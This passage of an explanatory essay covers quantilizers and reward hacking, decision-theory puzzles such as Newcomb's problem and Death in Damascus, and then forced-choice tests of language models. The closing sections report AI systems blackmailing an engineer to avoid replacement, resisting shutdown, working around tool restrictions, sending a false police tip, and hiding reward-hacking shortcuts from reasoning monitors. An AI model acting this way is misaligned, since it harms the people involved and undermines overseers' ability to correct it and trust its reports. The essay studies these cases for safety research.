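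Suppose one human action in 10,000 causes a disaster that costs 1,000 and that the proxy ignores. The average loss *k* is 0.1. If the proxy scores of human actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the trade-off is:

| Actions the agent samples from | Average proxy score | Highest possible chance of disaster | Highest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
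| All (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1% | 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes before selection becomes very strict. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score by about 50%, but makes the worst possible loss ten times as large.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it holds in a rich action space. Carey contrasts quantilizers with methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to human behaviour. In a continuous space, every action has zero probability in the base distribution, so human demonstrations can't rule out an unlimited loss from any particular action. A quantilizer avoids this problem by spreading its choice over many actions.

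When the agent gains new actions, the quantilizer remains safe only because it ignores any that people never use. A designer who wanted it to use them would need a new base distribution. Choosing uniformly from all available actions wouldn't be safe, since adding 99 harmful actions to a set of 10,000 that already contains one would raise the harmful share from 0.01% to about 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

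Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If the agent samples from the top 10% separately in each of ten decisions, a sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. Carey avoids this by treating each complete policy as one action. The agent then behaves only in ways that some person would have behaved from start to finish, which rules out both harmful and useful combinations of actions that no person would have carried out.

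Carey also proves that quantilization loses its advantage if the proxy can badly underestimate some actions. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. In Carey's tests on three simulated tasks, all the quantilizers did better than agents that simply maximised the proxy. One maximiser, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of walking. Sampling from the top 1% did much better than imitation on the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, though the agents learned from limited demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer.

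### Weaker optimisation and smaller sets

A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises the proxy. In the example with faulty scores, an agent that considered only 23 options would do better than one that considered 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation becomes stronger or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best level of optimisation, but the designer needs some measure of the true reward to find it.

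*MONA* (2025) limits how many steps ahead the agent optimises (its horizon). In one test environment, the agent can cheat by using boxes to block a camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise further ahead without cheating. *MONA* acknowledges that designers usually won't know how complicated the cheating strategy is, so they have to set the horizon conservatively. A new action that blocked the camera in one step would make a previously safe horizon unsafe. Shortening the horizon could prevent the agent from learning useful behaviour that takes many steps.

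Another approach is to improve the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes earlier work that averages the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. Averaging helps less with errors the models share, and an agent with many options may still find those.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a designer's proxy reward and learns a correction to it. The method repeatedly trains an agent on the corrected proxy, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and updates the correction. It matched or outperformed every alternative they tried on a small gridworld and on the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues used, two of which have continuous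 actions. The tests used preferences simulated from the true reward instead of human judgments.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions about the preferences, the repaired proxy is unhackable once the trained policy stops changing. But this result applies to only two policies, the trained one and the reference. It shows that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference, but doesn't cover a third policy that further training might produce. When they trained new agents on the repaired proxies for longer, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the glucose simulation.

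## Decision rules that work for two options and fail for three

A good method for comparing two options may not work for three, even when a single chooser knows every payoff. Philosophers ran into this problem while working out how to make decisions in cases where the choice is evidence about something it can't affect.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known decision of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already guessed what the player will do. If the predictor expected the player to take one box, the opaque box contains $1,000,000, and otherwise it is empty. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

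| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001 | 1 |

William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is.

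Evidential decision theory values each option by its average utility given that the chooser takes it. A player who takes one box will almost certainly find a million dollars, and a player who takes both will almost certainly get only $1,000, so the theory recommends one box. Causal decision theory instead uses the player's probabilities without revising them in light of the choice. The million dollars is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both gains another $1,000 either way, so this theory recommends both.

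Evidential decision theory leaves the guaranteed prize behind even when the predictor isn't very accurate. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes a version where the guaranteed prize is $10,000 and the predictions are right only 51% of the time. By the evidential calculation, taking one prize is worth 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000 and taking both is worth $500,000, so the theory still recommends taking one.

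Most decision theorists would take both. David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news about the world instead of to improve it. Some evidentialists reply that players already know which way they are leaning, so the final choice gives them no further news about the prediction. Gallow answers that people don't always know their own inclinations, or how those inclinations will lead to a choice.

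### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory has trouble when no option is better in every state. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's example, a traveller can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus. Death has predicted the traveller's choice and is waiting in that city. In an asymmetric version, the traveller's friends live in Aleppo, which makes it a better place both to live and to die:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
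|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If the traveller is more than 55% sure of staying, causal decision theory recommends leaving, because Death is probably in Aleppo. Once the traveller decides to leave, it recommends staying. In a refined version by Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, the traveller keeps adjusting the probability of staying until the recommendation stops changing, which happens at 55%. That still doesn't settle which city to choose. Evidential decision theory recommends Aleppo, since dying there is worth 100 and dying in Damascus is worth 0.

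The philosopher Abelard Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, considers a rule that gives the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and the evidential answer here. Write *V*(Y | X) for the expected utility of option Y on the supposition that the chooser takes X. The chooser should prefer X to Y if

*V*(X | X) − *V*(Y | X) > *V*(Y | Y) − *V*(X | Y).

Each side is the margin by which an option beats the other, supposing that option is chosen. If the traveller stays, Death is in Aleppo, and staying is worth 900 less than leaving would have been. If the traveller goes, Death is in Damascus, and going is worth 1,100 less than staying would have been. Staying loses by less, so the traveller should stay. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whichever option we suppose is chosen. Gallow uses the same rule for pairs of options, as does David James Barnett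 in an unpublished paper.

The rule is disputable even with two options. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a 2013 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Andy Egan's example of a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0. Almost nobody except a psychopath would press it. Under the rule, you should not press, because pressing loses by 90 and not pressing by only 10. But if killing the psychopaths were worth 100 instead of 10, you should press, even though pressing would still be almost certain suicide. Schwarz doesn't see why the larger number should matter.

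### Adding Babylon

Rearranging the inequality shows that the rule adds each option's values across the two suppositions. Aleppo's total is 100 + 1,100 = 1,200, and Damascus's is 1,000 + 0 = 1,000. The obvious extension to three options is to add three values for each.

Now suppose the traveller can also go to Babylon, where Death's more sadistic brother tortures and kills visitors. If Death predicts Babylon, he leaves the work to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo. Because Death's predictions are almost perfect, the payoffs for each prediction are also the values on the supposition that the traveller makes that choice:

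| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Go to Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1,500 |

Babylon is worse than the other cities whatever Death predicts, yet including it changes the verdict from Aleppo to Damascus. Babylon adds a third column, in which Death is again in Aleppo, so the sum includes the danger of Aleppo twice and the danger of Damascus once.

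The new option doesn't change the payoffs of the other two trips or where Death will probably be if the traveller takes them. It therefore passes the test of adding an option without changing anything else, unlike the whiskey, which made beer look moderate. Nobody seems to have defended adding up the totals as a general theory, but serious proposals have similar problems.

### Measuring against a benchmark

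In *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, Wedgwood (2013) proposes comparing each option with a benchmark, because a chooser should ignore how good the circumstances are and consider only how the options compare within them. In the simplest form of benchmark theory, the chooser supposes that they take a particular option, averages the values of all the options on that supposition, and subtracts this average from that option's value.

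With two options, this agrees with the two-option rule. It also survives the brother in Babylon, but Podgorski describes two variants that it doesn't survive. In the first, Death's sister is travelling from Babylon to Aleppo. If Death predicts Aleppo, she catches anyone heading for Babylon and takes them back to him, so going to Babylon is then worth 100 instead of −500. In the second, Death's family is holding a reunion in Babylon. Anyone who goes there gets −1, and if Death predicts Babylon, a relative catches the traveller in any city, which is also worth −1. The scores are:

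| Decision | Aleppo | Damascus | Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cities only | −450 | −550 | not available |
| Brother in Babylon | −100 | −200 | −700 |
| Sister from Babylon | −300 | −200 | −700 |
| Reunion in Babylon | −266 | −366 | 0 |

The sister makes Babylon less bad if Death predicts Aleppo. This raises the benchmark for staying in Aleppo from 200 to 400 and changes the verdict to Damascus. In the reunion case, the theory requires the traveller to go to Babylon because all the cities are equally bad supposing the traveller goes there, even though Babylon is never better than the other cities and usually worse.

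Changing the benchmark doesn't solve this. If the chooser measures each option against the best available instead of the average, the sister no longer reverses the verdict, but Babylon still wins in the reunion case. Wedgwood has a reason to avoid that benchmark even when there are only two options. If each option would be best given that the chooser takes it, both score 0, even if one is best by a wide margin and the other by almost nothing.

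Wedgwood recognised that bad options can distort the average. People could always give all their money to the politician they most despise, but that possibility shouldn't affect what they ought to do. He proposes excluding options that the chooser is virtually certain not to take, and options that are dominated, meaning never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Podgorski objects that evidential decision theory could also get Newcomb's problem "right" by excluding the dominated option beforehand. Rachael Briggs points out that a tiny change in an option's value can stop it from being excluded. If meeting Death in Babylon is worth −0.99999999999 instead of −1, Babylon is no longer dominated, and the theory goes from excluding it to requiring it.

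Schwarz gives a case in which there is nothing to exclude. Two identical twins in separate rooms can each press a red button, press a green button or do neither, and will almost certainly do the same thing. One twin's payoffs in dollars are:

| | Other twin presses red | Other twin presses green | Other twin does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press green | 0 | 10 | −40 |
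| Do neither | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Benchmark theory recommends doing neither. If the twins do neither, the three options average −10, so doing neither scores +10, while pressing either button scores +5. But a twin who does neither almost certainly gets $0 and could have had $10 by pressing red, while a twin who presses red almost certainly gets $10. The large loss from pressing green lowers the benchmark enough to make $0 look good. No option is dominated or close to it.

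### The Self-Esteem Theorem

Podgorski proves that better scoring formulas won't help. Suppose a theory gives every option an overall score calculated from the values *V*(Y | X), and that it satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ranking of X and Y then depends only on the four values that compare these two with each other. According to the Self-Esteem Theorem, it depends on only two of them, *V*(X | X) and *V*(Y | Y). Podgorski calls these the options' self-esteem because each is the value of an option on the assumption that it is chosen. Evidential decision theory compares these same two values.

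An example based on the proof shows why. Suppose the traveller can also go to Homs, and Death can catch people in both Aleppo and Homs if he predicts either:

| | Supposing Aleppo | Supposing Damascus | Supposing Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Homs | 100 | 500 | 100 |

All four values that compare Aleppo with Homs are 100, which favours neither city, so the two must get the same score. But the two-option rule ranks Aleppo above Damascus, since Aleppo loses by 900 and Damascus by 1,100, and Damascus above Homs, since Damascus loses to Homs by only 500. No set of scores can produce both of these rankings if Aleppo and Homs score the same.

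The full proof uses letters instead of these numbers. Aleppo and Homs have the same self-esteem but can differ in how they compare with Damascus on every other supposition. Since they must rank the same way against Damascus, those other comparisons can't affect the ranking. A theory that gives every option the same score also satisfies the theorem, but it would be useless.

The theorem applies only to theories that calculate a single score for each option from values of this kind. It doesn't apply to causal decision theory, which also uses the chooser's prior probabilities of taking each option, or to theories that compare options in pairs without scoring them.

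### Future selves as voters

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats decision rules as voting rules in which the voters are the chooser's possible future selves. One voter is the traveller who has stayed in Aleppo, another is the traveller who has gone to Damascus, and each ranks all the options given what they now believe. As Podgorski restates Briggs's result, no system of scores can always meet both of these conditions:

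- If no future self thinks that X is worse than Y, and at least one thinks it is better, then X ranks above Y.
- The ranking of X and Y depends only on the opinions of the self who takes X and the self who takes Y.

The second condition allows those two selves' opinions about other options to matter, so it is weaker than the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A decision with three options is still enough for a contradiction. Suppose the future selves rank the options like this:

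| Future self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took A | B | A | C |
| Took B | C | B | A |
| Took C | A | C | B |

The selves who took A and B both prefer B to A. If the self who took C agreed, the first condition would require B to rank above A. Under the second condition, that self's opinion makes no difference, so B must rank above A anyway. By the same argument, A ranks above C, and C ranks above B. The three rankings form a cycle, which scores can't represent.

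Evidential decision theory violates the first condition in Newcomb's problem, where both future selves agree that taking both boxes is better. Benchmark theory violates it in the reunion case. Adding up the values satisfies the first condition but violates the second, since the values of the self who goes to Babylon affect how Aleppo compares with Damascus.

In a forum discussion of *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, one reader suggested that knowing how strongly each self prefers an option might resolve the problem, as it does for some voting paradoxes. Another replied that Briggs's result covers theories that use this information. The second reader is right, because both conditions in the argument above let a theory use the strength of each preference, and the cycle still appears.

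Wedgwood rejects the first condition, saying that options should be judged by how strongly each "votes for" itself. But without that condition, benchmark theory can favour dominated options, so Wedgwood has to exclude them separately. Briggs also argues that most decisions resemble elections in which all the voters agree, so every plausible decision rule gives the same answer.

### Why the trouble starts at three

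A cycle needs at least three options, because two options can't each be strictly better than the other. The same threshold appears in voting theory. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (a tie counts as one), treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and breaks a tie in favour of a candidate who gains a supporter.

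With three candidates, majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters have the same rankings as the three future selves above, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, satisfying the independence of irrelevant alternatives and not copying one voter. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three candidates can win, and the method neither uses chance nor lets one voter decide the outcome, then some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. With two candidates, majority rule avoids both problems.

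Points systems show the same reversal as Babylon. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. If a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C withdraws, A wins three votes to two. Fishburn (1974) describes several paradoxes of this kind, including some where removing the losers turns a points winner into a loser. Fishburn's computer simulations suggest that the most extreme forms are very unlikely in practice.

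Cycles can also occur without voters or predictors. Suppose a gambler prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to roll higher. The first die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) discusses this kind of comparison and concludes that cyclical choices can be justified. However, a gambler who cared only about the average roll would be indifferent among the three dice, so the cycle depends on the method of comparison as well as the dice.

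### What pairs and triples can establish

Arrow and Amartya Sen also proved a more encouraging result about a single chooser. The chooser's choices between pairs form a complete ranking, without cycles, if two conditions hold. First, the chooser finds at least one option acceptable in every pair and every triple. Second, if X is ever acceptable when Y is available, then X is acceptable in any other menu that contains X and in which Y is acceptable.

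To see why, suppose A is acceptable against B, and B is acceptable against C, but only C is acceptable against A. When all three are available, at least one must be acceptable. If C is acceptable, B must be too, and if B is acceptable, A must be too. A is therefore acceptable even with C available, so it should also be acceptable in a choice between A and C alone, which contradicts the assumption that only C is.

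Three is therefore also the smallest number of options that can reveal a cycle, and checking every set of three will reveal any cycle if the chooser can compare every pair. The earlier contradiction about bets on shutdown needed four options only because its two conditions left two of the six pairs uncompared. However an agent ranked those two pairs, three of the options would form a cycle, or a tie would make the rankings inconsistent.

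Ten options form 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 1,013 menus of two or more options in total. Checking the pairs and triples is enough to establish that a ranking exists, but not that the chooser follows it on larger menus. A chooser could be consistent on every pair and triple and still pick the second-best option whenever there were four or more. To rule this out, the consistency condition must hold on the larger menus too. An agent with incomplete preferences, such as Thornley's research robot, can violate the condition with only three options.

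### Tournaments between options

Podgorski keeps the two-option rule and treats a larger decision as a tournament, applying the rule to every pair of options. One option defeats another if the rule ranks it higher. The permissible options are those in the top cycle, the smallest set whose members all defeat every option outside it. In all three Babylon cases, Aleppo defeats both Damascus and Babylon, so it is the only permissible choice.

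Under this theory, adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible. Also, a dominated option is never required, and is permissible only if the option that dominates it is too. These guarantees rule out everything that went wrong in Babylon. They don't rule out every effect of a third option, as Podgorski shows with an example from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. A perfect predictor has filled three crates according to which one the player will take:

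| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take crate A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take crate B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take crate C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With only A and B, B is the only permissible choice, because it is never worse than A and sometimes better. Adding C creates a cycle in which B defeats A, C defeats B, and A defeats C, so all three become permissible, including A. Podgorski considers this much less serious than the Babylon reversals, where the third option turns a forbidden choice into a required one. That seems right, but here the theory also permits taking C, which leaves the player with nothing.

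The tournament also ignores how large each victory is. C defeats B by 1, while A defeats C by 1,000. Gallow uses such margins to break cycles. In his example, a player takes one of three boxes, P, Q or R. A predictor puts $50 in R if it predicts P, $150 in P if it predicts Q, and $100 in Q if it predicts R. It is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. By the two-option rule, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett would accept a cycle of preferences here. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, so he starts with the strongest preference and drops any that would complete a cycle. This leaves P above Q above R.

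The sizes matter more in a case that Gallow takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A player points to a black or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the player not to choose. Its predictions are perfect for players who point with the left hand but no better than chance for those who point with the right. Pointing with the right hand also incurs a small fee, say $1. It is therefore worth $49 on average, while pointing with the left is worth nothing. But whatever is in the boxes, a player who points with the right hand would have saved $1 by pointing to the same box with the left.

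Each of the four options beats one other, loses to one and ties with one, and the victories form a single circle. A tournament that counts only wins, losses and ties can't distinguish the options, so it permits pointing with the left hand. Gallow's method keeps the two victories by $98 and drops the two by $2, so it recommends the right hand. A drawback is that it recommends dominated options. Gallow accepts this, arguing that being dominated doesn't count against an option when something similar is wrong with every alternative.

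### Giving up independence, or giving up two boxes

Gallow and Podgorski both let a third option change how two others compare, at least in some cases. Wedgwood rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives outright. He sees no reason why A and B should be ranked the same way with and without C, because these are different situations and nobody can be in both at once. He also shows that the two-option rule makes some disagreement unavoidable, since in a case with three boxes it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, and any ranking of all three must reverse at least one of these. Schwarz agrees that new options can matter, but replies that benchmark theory lets them matter in cases where they clearly shouldn't.

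Causal decision theory has this problem too. In another of Gallow's cases, box C always contains $40. If the predictor expected the player to take A, A is empty and B contains $100. If it expected B, B is empty and A contains $100. If it expected C, A and B each contain $40. The predictor is as accurate as before. Suppose the player initially thinks they are equally likely to choose each available option. When only A and C are available, causal decision theory values A at $28 and C at $40, so the player prefers C. The same is true for B and C. When all three are available, it values A and B at about $47 each, so the player prefers either of them to C. Players who take A or B get only $14 on average.

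Evidential decision theory avoids all of these reversals. It assigns Aleppo a value of 100 and Damascus a value of 0 whether or not the traveller can go to Babylon. But it implies that one should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, which was the main reason for looking for another theory.

Philosophers still dispute whether that objection is serious. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news and is flawed, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this, since several other theories also recommend taking one box. One is functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) propose in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a replacement for both standard theories. It evaluates the possible outputs of the chooser's decision procedure, rather than physical acts, by the outcomes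 they would lead to. A reliable predictor's guess depends on the same procedure, so a player who follows this theory takes one box without treating the choice merely as good news.

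## What two-option tests show about language-model agents

The payoffs are given for a traveller choosing between Aleppo and Damascus, but researchers have to infer a language model's preferences from its answers, and they usually offer it only two options. In a forced-choice test, the model has to pick one of the given options and can't decline, ask a question or suggest something else. An agent at work may be able to browse the web, run commands and write whatever it likes in an email, so its choice between two options may not predict what it will do when it has others.

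*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) raised this problem for a popular political questionnaire. It argues that forcing a model to pick from a list is unnatural because people don't use these models that way. Researchers agree that the format changes the answers but disagree on how. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reviews the conflicting evidence. In some research, models' survey answers looked almost random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In other research, models' cultural leanings became stronger when they could answer freely, and some comparisons found little difference. In one spot check, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side, though six answers is a very small sample.

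### Letting a model answer "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They then made a second ranking from the models' choices between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. In some versions of the test, models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", but the researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

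They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For 16 of the models, they also checked whether the more capable ones had a closer match:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings | Correlation between match and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Two answers | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
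| Neutral answers allowed | Two answers | Higher | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the questions about values raised the match between its stated preferences and its choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of these questions. Forced choice would have made them pick a side each time, and a single pick looks the same whether a model has a firm preference or none. With the weak preferences left out, the rest better predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas.

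The low match in the bottom row doesn't mean that models act against their stated values, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. A model that does so 99% of the time makes only 30 real decisions in 3,000 dilemmas, which is far too few to rank 16 values reliably. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case. An agent that would answer "depends" still has to act when it faces the dilemma during a task, and neither version of the test shows what it would do.

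Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and consistently made the match worse for Claude models. They compare this result with earlier work by Andy Liu and colleagues, where similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Instructions may work less well when a model has more values to balance, although the two sets also contained different values.

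### Choosing a task and then doing it

A choice in a written dilemma has no consequences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the decisions those models make in concrete scenarios. For example, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a trolley heading towards five people. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the second case is also hypothetical, since the model had no reason to think it was controlling a trolley.

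Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model chose and answered one question from each of 900 pairs. In another, it chose between two work tasks from different industries and began the one it picked. The models also had free time to write about anything or use a command line and the web.

To connect open behaviour with forced choice, Wang and colleagues used a language model to work backwards from the models' free writing to questions that would prompt similar answers. They mixed these with real questions from Quora, and nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to every other kind. This is good evidence that the two settings measure something in common. However, these were the only questions written by a language model, and they also found that models prefer well-written questions, so style may explain part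 of the result.

In other respects, the models' free and forced behaviour differed. When they had to choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, the more capable models tended more strongly to avoid the longer version if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. But more capable models also wrote more when they could write freely, so someone who saw only their free writing might have expected them to choose the longer task.

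A model can strongly prefer one option to another in a two-option test and still rarely choose it from a long menu. The most and least popular kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With a 600-point gap between two options, the model picks the favourite 97% of the time. Suppose it prefers one task this strongly to every alternative, and the relative appeal of the tasks stays the same as the menu grows. It would then pick that task 78% of the time from a menu with nine alternatives, 24% with a hundred, and 3% with a thousand. The decline would be smaller if many of the alternatives were nearly identical, because they would compete mostly with each other.

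### Blackmail or replacement

The best-known two-option test of a language model comes from the AI company Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's safety. In the test, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to think about how its choices will affect its goals in the long run. It reads emails implying that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

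Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. With more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The system card gives no percentage for this preference, but it is clear evidence that adding options can improve behaviour. The 84% blackmail rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone if it could do other things. For example, if it sent a plea in 95% of runs and otherwise behaved as in the original test, it would use blackmail in only about 4% of runs.

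Adding the option to plead is like adding a raincoat to the choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. Pleading becomes the model's first choice instead of blackmail, but the model may still prefer blackmail to being replaced. If the decision-makers reject the plea and the model gets another turn, it has only the original two options again. The restricted test is therefore useful for learning what a model does when its acceptable options run out, even though this may rarely happen.

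The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that newer Claude models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer blackmail anyone in these tests and get perfect scores on Anthropic's wider set of tests for similar behaviour. But a model that no longer takes one harmful action in a known scenario may still take others. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript, and coached a person acting on their behalf. It presents these as concrete cases for which developers can build new measurements and safeguards.

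### More options and worse behaviour

Sometimes a model behaves worse because it can choose what to work on. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was −310 Elo points, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Offering two questions is enough to reveal this, but a test that asked one question and checked the answer for honesty would miss it, because the model avoids the unwelcome truth by answering a different question.

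More powerful tools can also lead to more drastic action. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes scenarios in which the model had a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", and its users were doing something seriously wrong. The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic accepts that intervening may be right in principle, but warns that the model could act on incomplete or misleading information. The tools probably weren't the only cause, since the scenario and the instruction also encouraged bold action.

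In the shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research, models also acted instead of describing what they would do. Critics replied that the models that resisted may have been following unclear instructions rather than trying to survive, which would explain why clearer instructions reduced the resistance. The experiment doesn't show how often models resist as the number of available actions changes, though a model with no way to prevent shutdown couldn't have resisted.

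Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models did in less controlled settings, on real websites and servers, during tests and everyday work at the company. In most of the cases described, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. It got past limits on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

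Claude also submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude's message to the Philadelphia police: "I may have information regarding this case." Fortune identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model to get perfect scores on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behaviour. Those scores are consistent with the false tip, because the tests involve threats to the model or conflicts over its goals, and nobody had thought to test whether it would invent evidence about a murder.

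Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. We therefore know that Claude sometimes works around restrictions when it can, but not how often it stops instead.

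Anthropic's immediate response was to give the agents fewer possible actions. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. This protects other people's websites, but it also makes the tests less like the work they are supposed to predict.

### Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention

Having more ways to do the same thing also matters in training. A model rewarded for solving problems can solve them properly or take a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work. If it also writes out its reasoning, it can take the shortcut openly or without mentioning it. A penalty on what the model writes does not distinguish an unmentioned shortcut from honest work.

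In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the proportion of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

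A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same amount, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
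| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% figure is much larger because it measures how often the model used shortcut-related words. The model may still have mentioned most of its shortcuts but said less about them.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less, but not that it caused the 26% rise, because training for reward can encourage shortcuts by itself. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it to build any released model. Still, the result resembles what happened when designers blocked one way of avoiding shutdown and agents used another. It is also a real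 example of a hackable proxy, since the model could improve its score by hiding a shortcut instead of giving it up.

### Which assumptions a test can check

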